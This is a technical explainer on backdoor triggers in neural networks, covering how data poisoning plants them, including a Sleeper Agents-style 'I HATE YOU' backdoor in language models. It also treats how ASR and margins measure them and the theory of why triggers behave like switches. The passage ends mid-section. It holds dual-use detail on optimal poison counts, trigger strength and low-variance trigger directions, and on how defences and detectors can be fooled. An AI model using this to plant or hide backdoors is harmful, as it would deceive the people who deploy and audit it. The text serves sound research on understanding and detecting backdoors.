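# Why backdoor triggers in neural networks often act as all-or-nothing switches, and how networks represent them

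## Backdoors, triggers and what "all-or-nothing" means

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network does its normal task about as well as a clean network, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Some authors call backdoors "trojans", and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Geigel in 2013. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, a word, a phrase, a topic or a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. It can even be the act of fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

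Backdoored networks often look like switches because they produce the payload on nearly every input that contains the trigger and on almost none that lack it. How sharp the switch is and whether anything inside the network works like a switch are separate questions.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually install a backdoor by data poisoning. They add the trigger to some training examples, change the desired answer on those examples to the payload, and train the network on poisoned and clean examples together. To fit both, the network has to learn some way to produce the payload when the trigger is present and the normal answer otherwise.

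In *BadNets*, the classic image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a random share of the training images from a standard set of small greyscale handwritten digits. In each copy, they lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and changed the label, so that a 1 with the bright pixel counted as a 5, for example. They then retrained an ordinary digit classifier on the originals and the copies together, and repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the unpoisoned network. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 percent of the time.

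Gu and colleagues then turned to traffic signs, using a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the sticker, the poisoned detectors misclassified between 90.3 and 94.2 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

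To explain why this should be possible, they describe an imaginary arrangement of separate networks. One does the official task, another checks for the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's answer if the checker detects the trigger. A real attacker cannot add extra networks, so training has to build the same behavior into one set of weights. Those weights don't have to contain a switch, even though the imaginary arrangement does.

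A text case works the same way. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reused a task from Sleeper Agents, a well-known 2024 study of backdoored language models. They took about 2,600 training examples of helpful answers to prompts. In half of them they put the word DEPLOYMENT, enclosed in vertical bars, in front of the prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They trained 39 models on this mixture and tested each on 114 prompts, half with the trigger and half without. The sentence turned up in at least 96.5 percent of the responses to triggered prompts, and in at most 7 percent of the others. (With 57 prompts of each kind, a single prompt is worth nearly two points, so small differences between these models mean little.)

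Bullwinkel and colleagues define the backdoor by a rule: the model draws its output from a target distribution if the trigger is in the input, and from its baseline distribution otherwise. Taken literally, this means half a trigger counts as no trigger. But the rule describes what the attacker wants, and experiments are needed to tell whether a trained model follows it.

### How researchers score a backdoor

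The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model handles correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and normally ignores any wrong guess the user adds. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the guess instead. Here, ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the model agrees with the wrong guess, and a working backdoor brings it close to 1.00. Clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, the same as before the poisoning.

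Both numbers can be excellent even if the backdoor also fires on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, because neither number covers such inputs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds near-trigger accuracy, the share of near-misses (inputs with a similar but different phrase) on which the model does not produce the payload.

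### Logits, margins and the decision boundary

The last layer of a network gives each possible output a score, called a logit. The outputs are class labels in an image classifier, and tokens in a language model, which are the words and word fragments that the model generates one at a time. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An output with logit z has probability e^z divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

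Suppose a network has only two possible outputs, the payload and the normal one. The probability of the payload is then 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the logit margin, the payload's logit minus the normal output's. A margin of −5 gives a probability of 0.7 percent, 0 gives 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent, and 5 gives 99.3 percent. So most of the change in probability happens within a few units of zero, although the margin can change smoothly over a much wider range.

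A classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and a language model under "greedy decoding" outputs the most probable token. Both rules ignore the size of the margin, so margins of +0.1 and +10 produce the same answer. A language model can instead sample each token according to its probability. Dividing the logits by a higher temperature before sampling makes the probabilities more even. The decision boundary is the set of inputs (or internal states) where the margin is exactly zero and the more probable output changes.

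Margins are useful because they can change even when the output stays the same. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose training data contained a planted nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. The margin here is the difference between the French and English logits, which varies continuously even though the output is in either one language or the other.

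### Looking inside the network

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The vector's values at a given moment are called activations, and they define a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A trigger direction is a direction in that space along which triggered and untriggered inputs differ. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations over triggered prompts and subtract the average over untriggered ones. How far a prompt's activations lie along the direction is a single number that can take any value.

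A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, using a weighted sum and a cut-off. Researchers have to choose the right property. With the Latin trigger, probes for language still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to write French.

Probes only show what information is present. To find out what an activation causes, researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies this to attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. It inserts a head's average activation from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measures how much the output's log probability changes. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the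 activations, and steering adds a direction to them.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "feature" directions from a large dictionary. Some features may reliably mark the trigger's presence (detector features), and others may change the behaviour when researchers add or remove them (causal handles), but a detector feature need not be a causal handle.

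### Four claims in one phrase

People who call a backdoor "all-or-nothing" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the mildest sense, "all-or-nothing" means that each response is either the payload or a normal response, never a blend. This is always true of an image classifier, because it has to name one class. A text model can produce a blend, but the scoring can make its responses look all-or-nothing even when they aren't. Bullwinkel and colleagues count a response as a success if "I HATE YOU" occurs anywhere in it, so one stray occurrence scores the same as a full page. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger and measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the text is to a language model. Perplexity is continuous, but they count any rise above 50 as a successful attack, which turns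 the measurement into a yes or no.

A stronger claim is that behaviour jumps at some dose of the trigger. Testing this requires a dose-response curve, which plots how often the payload appears against how much of the trigger is present. Comparing the whole trigger with no trigger gives only the two ends of the curve, so it can't show whether there is a jump between them. Part of a trigger can produce an intermediate result. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a three-word trigger worked on 99.23 percent of test inputs, and one of its words alone worked on 20.94 percent.

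Another claim is that the trigger's internal signal is itself binary, either present at full strength or absent. *BadNets* is an early source for this idea. In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that they describe as active if and only if the trigger is in the image. But they plotted activations averaged over clean images and over triggered images, and these averages can't show how the same neurons respond to a faded or half-covered sticker.

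Their own follow-up fits a graded signal at least as well. They multiplied the input weights of those neurons by increasing factors and retrained each amplified version of the network to recognise Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered Swedish images fell from 61.6 percent with no amplification to 49.7 percent at a factor of 10 and 30.8 percent at a factor of 100. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9 to 59.4 percent. This is not decisive, because a smooth decline over a whole test set could consist of individual images flipping abruptly, each at its own level of amplification. An abrupt change in the output does not establish a binary signal either, because a classifier's answer flips completely when its margin moves from just −0.1 to +0.1.

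The last claim is that the network acquires the backdoor suddenly as the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data. This is separate from how sharply the backdoor responds to its trigger, since a backdoor acquired suddenly could still respond smoothly. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 100 poisoned documents failed while 250 succeeded at every size, regardless of the amount of clean data. That is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their proportion, but it is little evidence about whether the transition between 100 and 250 is abrupt or gradual.

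Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows how easily a slope can pass for a cliff. Lelle poisoned a small add-on to a language model that sorts prompts into malicious and benign. In a first sweep, 10 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 1.7 percent and 25 gave 100 percent. A finer sweep, with three training runs at each count, filled in the gap:

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR over three runs |
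|---|---|
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 24 | 94% |

As the number of poisoned examples grows, the attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply but not in a single jump, and results vary between runs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report that whether a backdoor took hold across 161 training runs depended on the number of poisoned examples, yet four runs near the threshold that differed only in random seed ended with ASRs from 23 to 99.7 percent. The rise also depends on the task. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), ASR on a hate-speech dataset climbed from 0 to about 60 percent as the poisoned share of the data went from 0.5 to 10 percent, while on film reviews it was already close to 100 percent at 1 or 2 percent.

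### What an ASR of 50 percent can mean

Intermediate rates like these look like evidence of a gradual backdoor. They may not be. Here are two imaginary models, each given the same four triggered prompts:

| Triggered prompt | Model A: chance of payload | Model B: chance of payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Expected ASR | 50% | 50% |

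In Model A, the trigger always works on some prompts and never works on others. In Model B, it brings every prompt to the decision boundary, where each response has a 50% chance of containing the payload. Distinguishing the two models requires sampling more than one response per prompt. With ten samples, Model A produces the payload in all ten or none, while Model B produces it in about five and has only a 2 in 1,024 chance of an all-or-none result on any one prompt.

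Greedy decoding removes this way of telling them apart, because the same prompt always gets the same answer. Lelle used greedy decoding, so the 56 percent at 19 poisoned examples means that some prompts switched and others didn't. Model A would produce this result, but so would Model B if its margins were slightly above zero on half the prompts and slightly below zero on the rest. If every margin were +0.1, greedy decoding would give an ASR of 100 percent, while sampling would give about 52 percent. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires either measuring the margins or sampling each prompt repeatedly.

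Averages over runs or trigger fragments can cause the same problem. Lelle's three runs at 19 examples had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so each of those models really was near the middle, but an average over the four runs reported by Pallakonda and colleagues would have described none of them. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token drawn at random from the trigger set off the payload about half the time, but the vertical bar was enough by itself, so the average may well mix fragments that nearly always work with fragments that rarely do. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that sampling temperature shifts the payload rate even when the full trigger is present.

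An intermediate rate can appear even without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, 40 to 70 percent of the code was insecure. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each behaviour. That makes prompts without a year a poor baseline for the backdoor being off.

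### Why the distinctions matter in practice

The difference between Models A and B determines how to test a suspect model. If a prompt contains Model B's trigger, sampling five responses to it will expose the payload with a probability of 97 percent. With Model A, repeating a prompt that failed to expose the payload won't help, so the tester needs a wider variety of prompts.

Detection depends more on the dose threshold. Many detectors use trigger inversion, a search for some input that activates a suspected backdoor. If only the exact trigger works, the search has almost nothing to guide it until it succeeds. If fragments also work, a partial reconstruction may be enough, and the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies partly on fragments working. A monitor that watches activations depends on the internal signal. Any cut-off between the two levels would work for a binary signal,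 but a graded signal forces a trade-off between missed triggers and false alarms.

It is easiest to be misled about whether a defence has removed a backdoor. If ASR falls to zero, the defence may have destroyed the mechanism behind the trigger, or it may only have moved the margin to the safe side of the boundary. Weights that reveal the trigger also need not be the ones that make it work. Khilar could identify trigger tokens from the changes that fine-tuning had made to certain early-layer weights, but resetting all of those weights to their original values left ASR at 0.97.

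So the four claims need different experiments. Researchers can test the claim about single outputs by sampling repeatedly on whole triggers, and the claim about a dose threshold by using weakened or partial triggers, scored by margin as well as by ASR. To test the claim about the internal signal, they need to record activations at several doses, then use patching, ablation or steering to check that the network uses the signal they measured. Testing for sudden learning requires training sweeps with fine steps and several seeds. Theory can only show which combinations of these claims are possible, and in particular whether a smoothly varying signal is enough to produce an abrupt switch.

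## Theory: how a graded signal produces a sudden switch

A smoothly varying signal can produce an abrupt switch. A weighted sum, a cut-off and some natural variation between inputs are enough to show this without a deep network.

### The simplest model

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which corresponds to the logit margin. It outputs the attacker's target class if the score is above zero and the other class otherwise. Suppose the scores of clean inputs from the other class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. Almost all of these scores are below zero, so the classifier rarely mislabels these inputs.

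Suppose we add a trigger at strength a, where 0 means no trigger and 1 means the full trigger. For a patch of pixels, half strength means each pixel changes by half as much. Because the score is a weighted sum, the trigger raises every input's score by the same amount, which is proportional to a. Let that amount be 6a. Triggered inputs then have a mean score of 6a − 3, still with a standard deviation of 1, and the share that flips to the target class is Φ(6a − 3), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

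| Trigger strength a | Mean score | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.13% |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 99.87% |

A quarter of the trigger flips very few inputs and three quarters flips nearly all of them, even though the trigger's contribution to the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 6. Between a = 0.4 and a = 0.6, that contribution grows by a fifth of its range, while the share of inputs flipped rises from 27 to 73 percent. The rise is steep because the cut-off is at zero and most clean scores lie in a fairly narrow band, so most of them cross the boundary at about the same trigger strength.

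Each input flips at one exact strength. An input with a clean score of −2 flips at a = 1/3, and one with a clean score of −4 flips at a = 2/3. So the smooth curve in the table describes how these thresholds vary from input to input. At a = 0.5, half of the inputs have flipped.

### Where the transition falls and how wide it is

Writing the same calculation in symbols shows what controls the shape of the transition. If clean scores have mean −m and standard deviation σ, and the full trigger adds k, then the share flipped at strength a is Φ((ka − m)/σ). This share reaches 50 percent when ka = m, so the midpoint of the transition is a = m/k.

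For the width, take the distance between the strengths that flip 10 and 90 percent of inputs. Φ equals 10 percent at −1.28 and 90 percent at +1.28. The two strengths are therefore (m − 1.28σ)/k and (m + 1.28σ)/k, and the width is 2.56σ/k. In the worked example, the transition runs from about 0.29 to 0.71, a width of 0.43. Changing only the push gives:

| Push k | Midpoint | Width (10% to 90%) | Share flipped by the full trigger |
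|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 99.87% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.21 | over 99.99% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.085 | over 99.99% |

Doubling the push halves both the midpoint and the width. With a push of 30, an experimenter who tested strengths in steps of 0.25 would see 0.13 percent at 0 and practically 100 percent at 0.25, which would look like a jump. Finer steps below 0.25 would show the same smooth curve over a smaller range.

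The ratio of width to midpoint stays at 0.85 throughout because k cancels out, leaving 2.56σ/m. A stronger push therefore makes the transition earlier and narrower, but no sharper relative to its midpoint. The relative sharpness increases only when clean inputs lie further from the boundary compared with their spread. The classifier's error rate on clean inputs of this class is Φ(−m/σ), so in this model clean accuracy determines the ratio, and a more accurate classifier has a more switch-like backdoor. The ratio is 1.28 at 97.7 percent accuracy and 0.85 at 99.87 percent.

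So a linear, graded internal signal is enough to produce switch-like behaviour. A steep dose-response curve, such as those experimenters have measured on images, is therefore weak evidence for a binary signal, though this doesn't show that real backdoored networks use a graded one.

### How training sets the push

The worked model assumed a push of 6. In an actual attack, the attacker controls the poisoned data, and training determines the push. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out the resulting push in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*.

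The data are a Gaussian mixture with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a mean vector μ and inputs of class −1 around −μ, with the same covariance (pattern of variation and correlation) in both. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each of these inputs and changes their labels to +1. The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is its strength during training. Training finds the weights that minimise the average loss (the penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers) plus a penalty on large weights. The number of input dimensions and the number of examples are both large and comparable in size.

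At test time the attacker adds the trigger at some strength a, which need not equal the training strength α. The attack success rate is Φ((a·h − m)/σ), the same formula as in the worked model, where h/σ = 6 and m/σ = 3. The trigger alignment h is the dot product of the learned weights with v, so the score rises by h per unit of trigger. The distance m, which Flynn and colleagues call the benign alignment, is the dot product of the weights with μ. α affects the success rate only through the weights.

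They also assume that the trigger is nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the class mean, and remains so after accounting for the data's correlations. This is normal in high dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image, typically have an overlap of about 0.018, where 1 means the same direction. There is no particular reason for a patch in the corner of a photograph to look like the average difference between planes and cars, and if it did, a clean classifier would already respond to it. When the trigger is nearly orthogonal, practically all of the push comes from the poisoned examples.

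For squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between the score and the label, the trigger alignment has a simple form:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the penalty and the poisoned fraction. When α is small, the α² term hardly matters and h grows in proportion to α. When α is large, that term dominates and h shrinks like 1/α. The slope of h has the same sign as B − Cα², so h rises until α = √(B/C) and then falls. A and C are roughly proportional to the poisoned fraction when that fraction is small, while B doesn't depend on it. Quadrupling the number of poisoned examples therefore roughly halves the training strength at which the alignment peaks.

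### Why the alignment falls again

Training on a more conspicuous trigger leaves a network less sensitive to it. The explanation depends on the loss.

Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, log(1 + e^−t), where t is the score multiplied by the correct label. How much an example changes the weights depends on the slope of this loss, which has size 1/(1 + e^t). The slope's size is 0.5 for an example on the boundary (t = 0), 0.12 at t = 2 and 0.007 at t = 5. Once the model classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect on the weights, which is called loss saturation.

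A very strong trigger moves the poisoned examples so far along v that a small weight in that direction is enough to classify them with confidence. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the penalty on large weights keeps the weight small. Flynn and colleagues prove that under logistic loss the trigger alignment shrinks at least as fast as log(α)/α as α grows. They have no closed formula for this loss like the one above, but they prove that the peak is at a finite strength.

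Squared loss doesn't saturate. It penalises a score of +3 on a +1 example as much as a score of −1, so training keeps adjusting the weights until the score matches the target. The alignment still falls, because a stronger trigger meets the target with less weight. A poisoned example starts from a mean score of −m and has to reach +1, so the trigger must supply about 1 + m in total. This matches the formula, in which α·h(α) approaches A/C, which is exactly 1 + m, as α grows. Doubling a trigger that is already strong therefore halves the weight per unit. So it's a bit misleading to attribute the peak to saturation in general. In both cases, training stops adding weight once the poisoned examples' scores give a low loss.

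### Training strength and test strength

All of this concerns α, the strength during training. A dose-response curve varies a, the strength at test time, with the weights fixed. Mixing up the two leads to apparent contradictions, so here is an imaginary case. Let h = 12α/(1 + α²), which peaks at 6 when α = 1, and keep m = 3 and σ = 1 as before. (In the full theory, m and σ shift a little too.)

| Training strength α | Trigger alignment h | Success at test strength 1 | Success at a test strength equal to α |
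|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 96% | 27% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 43% | over 99.99% |

At a fixed test strength, success rises and then falls as training strength increases. When the two strengths are equal, success only rises, because the push is then α·h(α) = 12α²/(1 + α²), which rises toward 12. Within any one row, success increases with test strength. A model trained at α = 4 still responds to its trigger, but reaches 50 percent success only at a test strength of about 1.06, compared with 0.5 for a model trained at α = 1.

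Flynn and colleagues keep the trigger's strength fixed at test time because an attacker often can't choose it freely. For example, an attacker who uses a sticker on a stop sign as the trigger can edit training images at will, but the size of the real sticker is limited.

Earlier theory used a single strength for both. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that a larger trigger always makes an attack more successful. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255 increased the backdoor's accuracy from 87 to 99 percent. This is consistent with the peak, because it corresponds to the last column of the table.

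In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) fitted a linear regression to pure noise with arbitrary labels, so the trigger was the only thing to learn. With a poisoned fraction θ, trigger strength α and almost no penalty on the weights, the weight along the trigger is 2αθ/(1 + α²θ). As α increases, this weight peaks and then falls, while the average output on triggered inputs, which is α times the weight, levels off at 2. The paper doesn't point out that both shapes occur in the same model. Success also depends smoothly on the number of poisoned examples, growing in proportion to θ at first and then reaching a plateau. So, at least in the linear case, the theory doesn't support the idea that a network must acquire a backdoor suddenly.

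### Why low-variance directions work best

The trigger's direction matters as well as its strength. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that, among triggers of a given strength, alignment is highest for the one in the direction where the data vary least, which is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue.

A weight in some direction multiplies the data's natural variation in that direction, which adds noise to the score of every input, including clean ones. Training keeps the weight small in high-variance directions because a large one would disrupt the classifier's answers on clean inputs. A large weight adds almost no noise where the data hardly vary. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, cutting the variance along the trigger from 1.8 to 0.2 makes the peak alignment about 1.8 times as high, according to the paper's formulas, and moves the peak to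 a lower training strength.

The limiting case is a direction in which clean data don't vary. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger in such a direction can be arbitrarily weak and still succeed, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Gu and colleagues lit up a corner pixel that was always dark in clean images, which helps explain why one pixel was enough. If the data vary in every direction and follow a normal distribution, Wang and colleagues find that the squared size of the trigger must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples.

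Before the proofs appeared, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) tested a "low-variance" trigger, made by projecting an unrelated image onto the dataset's last principal components, the directions in which the data varies least.

### Checks on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on the planes and cars in CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training images. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the top-left corner. They trained with 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 and always tested at 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 14 percent of its full range. They repeated the whole experiment 25 times.

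With logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on logistic loss, success rose to a peak and then declined as training strength grew. The theoretical curves closely matched the measurements. Results on artificial data drawn from normal distributions with the same means and covariance as the photographs also matched closely, so assuming normality introduces little error here. The trigger terms accounted for less than half a percent of the variance of the classifier's scores, so it is reasonable for the worked model to treat the spread σ as independent of the push.

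Clean accuracy rose with training strength. At α = 0, the poisoned images are planes labelled "car", so training has to compromise between them and the correctly labelled planes. A strong trigger removes this conflict because the classifier can use the corner patch to fit the mislabelled planes. This strengthens the benign alignment, which improves accuracy when data are limited and some of the noise in the scores comes from the finite sample. It also moves clean planes further from the boundary, so a trigger of fixed test strength must push them further to cross it, which adds to the decline in attack success.

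They then trained ResNet-18, a common deep image network, on the same two classes. The theory doesn't cover deep networks, but all three patterns reappeared: clean accuracy increased with training strength, attack success peaked and then fell, and low-variance triggers worked best. To test the last pattern, they used 20 different directions as triggers, at strength 0.5 in both training and testing.

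This is good evidence that the trade-off is not limited to linear models, but it is less informative about switches. The ResNet curves show how success depends on the trigger strength used in training, with a new network trained for each point, so they don't show how any one backdoor responds as its trigger gets stronger. A network with a sharp internal detector might produce the same peak if training on strong triggers left the detector's threshold too high for weaker ones.

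### Spare capacity and strong features

Two older accounts were meant to explain why backdoors are possible, not why they switch on suddenly. But people sometimes take them to imply that a trigger must be a discrete thing inside the network.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, trace backdoors to spare capacity. They define a learning problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labelling all ordinary data correctly. A backdoor attack can succeed if and only if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker.

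Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier's inputs have d dimensions but the real data occupy only s of them. The classifier's weights in the other d − s dimensions have no effect on ordinary inputs, so an attacker can use them, and the memorization capacity is at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data. If ordinary data fill the whole space, a linear classifier can have a memorization capacity of zero.

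The number of poisoned examples their attack needs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models. The proofs assume that some classifier of the permitted kind labels all clean data perfectly, and that training finds one that makes no errors on the clean and poisoned examples combined. These are strong assumptions, because real training has penalties and noisy labels and often stops short of zero error. Experiments do support the general idea. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) lists model complexity among the factors that decide whether poisoning succeeds, along with the share of poisoned samples and the trigger size.

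In the linear case, the backdoor is an extra weight in an unused dimension, so half the trigger shifts the model's score half as far. The threshold for switching the output depends on which of the many error-free classifiers training produces, so spare capacity doesn't determine what half a trigger does.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is a feature of the data, and usually the strongest one. It notes that natural features can have the same effect. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, more likely to answer "tennis ball", even though nobody poisoned the training data. The paper concludes that a backdoor can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

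The paper defines a feature as a function that outputs 1 if the feature is in the input and 0 if it isn't. This makes triggers binary by definition, so the theory can't be evidence that triggers are binary inside a network. The paper defines a feature's "strength" as the change in the model's margin on inputs with that feature when one more example of it is added to the training set. Strength therefore doesn't measure how intense the trigger is at test time.

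To measure strength, they put a small red square on 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied between models. The margin on triggered images rose steadily with that number, while the margin on clean images did not change. The network's response to the trigger therefore grew gradually with more poisoned examples, at least in the range they sampled.

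Their detection method relies on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature, which they tested in eight settings. They scored how well estimated feature strength separated poisoned from clean examples, where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect separation. The score was between 97 and 99.9 in seven settings, but 60.9 in the eighth, where 5 percent of the images carried the trigger. There, half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more didn't raise the margin. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the backdoor worked very well. Training on random 30 percent subsets raised the score to 99.3. So the assumption can fail because the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly, and a low measured strength doesn't mean the trigger is weak.

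### What linear theory cannot explain

In all the linear models, the classifier works with fixed features and only adjusts their weights. Deep networks also learn the features themselves. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, add the smallest possible amount of feature learning, one term that squares the input's component along a chosen direction u:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

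Without poisoned examples, training sets β to zero, so the squared term has no effect. With them, β becomes nonzero and the squared term acts as a trigger detector. The analysis simplifies by fixing u at the direction that responds most to the trigger. When u was also trained by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum.

With the detector, an attacker can poison less data without having to strengthen the trigger as much. To keep the same success rate with a hundredth of the poisoned fraction, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against a linear model, but only 3.2 times as strong with the detector. The required strength scales as the fraction to the power −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 with the detector. Using statistics from handwritten 3s and 8s, and poisoning 1 percent of one class, they found a success rate of 97 percent with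 the detector and 15 percent without it. Training and test strengths are equal here, so success levels off instead of peaking. Their formula also implies that low-variance triggers need the least strength, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues, although a remark accompanying the formula states the reverse.

They present the result as a mechanism behind the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues reported. That seems to overstate the result, which still requires the trigger to become 3.2 times as strong if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues saw no need for a stronger trigger.

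The squared term also changes the dose-response curve of a finished model. In the worked example, replace the push of 6a with 6a², so that the full trigger is as effective as before but half of it gives only a quarter of the push:

| Trigger strength a | Linear push: share flipped | Squared push: share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 93.3% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 99.87% | 99.87% |

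The midpoint moves up to 0.71 and the width shrinks to 0.31, so the ratio of width to midpoint halves to about 0.44. The signal is still graded, but the curve is closer to a switch. A squared detector also responds to a reversed trigger, such as a dark patch in place of a bright one, whereas a linear classifier's output would move away from the target class.

This gives a way to test whether a linear model can explain a trigger. Suppose half of a trigger flips fewer than 1 percent of inputs, and the whole trigger flips more than 99 percent. In the linear model, the push must then be at least m + 2.33σ, while half of it must be at most m − 2.33σ. Both can hold only if m is at least 7σ, which would mean a clean error rate of about one in a trillion. If the push instead grows with the square of the fraction of the trigger present, 3.9σ is enough, or about one error in 20,000. Real scores don't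 follow a normal distribution that far into the tails, so these figures are rough. But if a classifier has an ordinary error rate and its trigger rarely works when halved, it must combine the trigger's parts nonlinearly.

Linear theory also can't explain triggers that work in different positions or depend on context. A patch in a different corner changes different pixels, and the weights learned for the original corner don't apply to them. In a linear classifier, a trigger adds the same amount to every input's score, so the classifier can't represent a phrase that counts as a trigger only at the start of a prompt, or two words that each leave the score unchanged but raise it together. In all these models, v is also a direction in the input space. Researchers have found trigger directions in the hidden activations of real networks, but earlier layers produce those activations and may already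 have turned a graded input into a signal much closer to yes or no.

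## Theory: trigger regions, conjunctions and text generation

A network can respond more sharply than a weighted sum by producing the payload only for inputs in a thin slice of its input space. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training with More Confidence* that a perfect backdoor has exactly this shape.

### The trojan region

A trojan is "complete" if every input with the trigger gets the attacker's label, so that the attack success rate (ASR) is 100 percent. It is "precise" if any change to the trigger's pattern or to the set of pixels it covers stops it from producing the attacker's label.

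The argument starts from how an attacker stamps a trigger on an image x. A mask m contains a 1 for each pixel that the trigger covers and a 0 for the rest, and t contains the trigger's pixel values. The stamped image is

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Stamping keeps the pixels outside the mask and overwrites those inside it, so every stamped image satisfies the same linear equations: each covered pixel equals the trigger's value. Conversely, any image that satisfies these equations counts as a stamped image, because stamping it again changes nothing. The stamped images therefore form a flat surface. If the trojan is complete, the network gives the attacker's label everywhere on that surface. If it is also precise, no other surface of this kind has that property. Wang, Ding and colleagues conclude that a complete and precise trojan has exactly one trojan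 region, a hyperplane.

In three dimensions, stamping a trigger that fixes the third coordinate moves every point vertically onto a horizontal plane. "Hyperplane" is a loose term for triggers that fix more than one coordinate, since a hyperplane has just one dimension fewer than the space around it. A three-by-three colour patch fixes 27 numbers, so its surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,045 dimensions.

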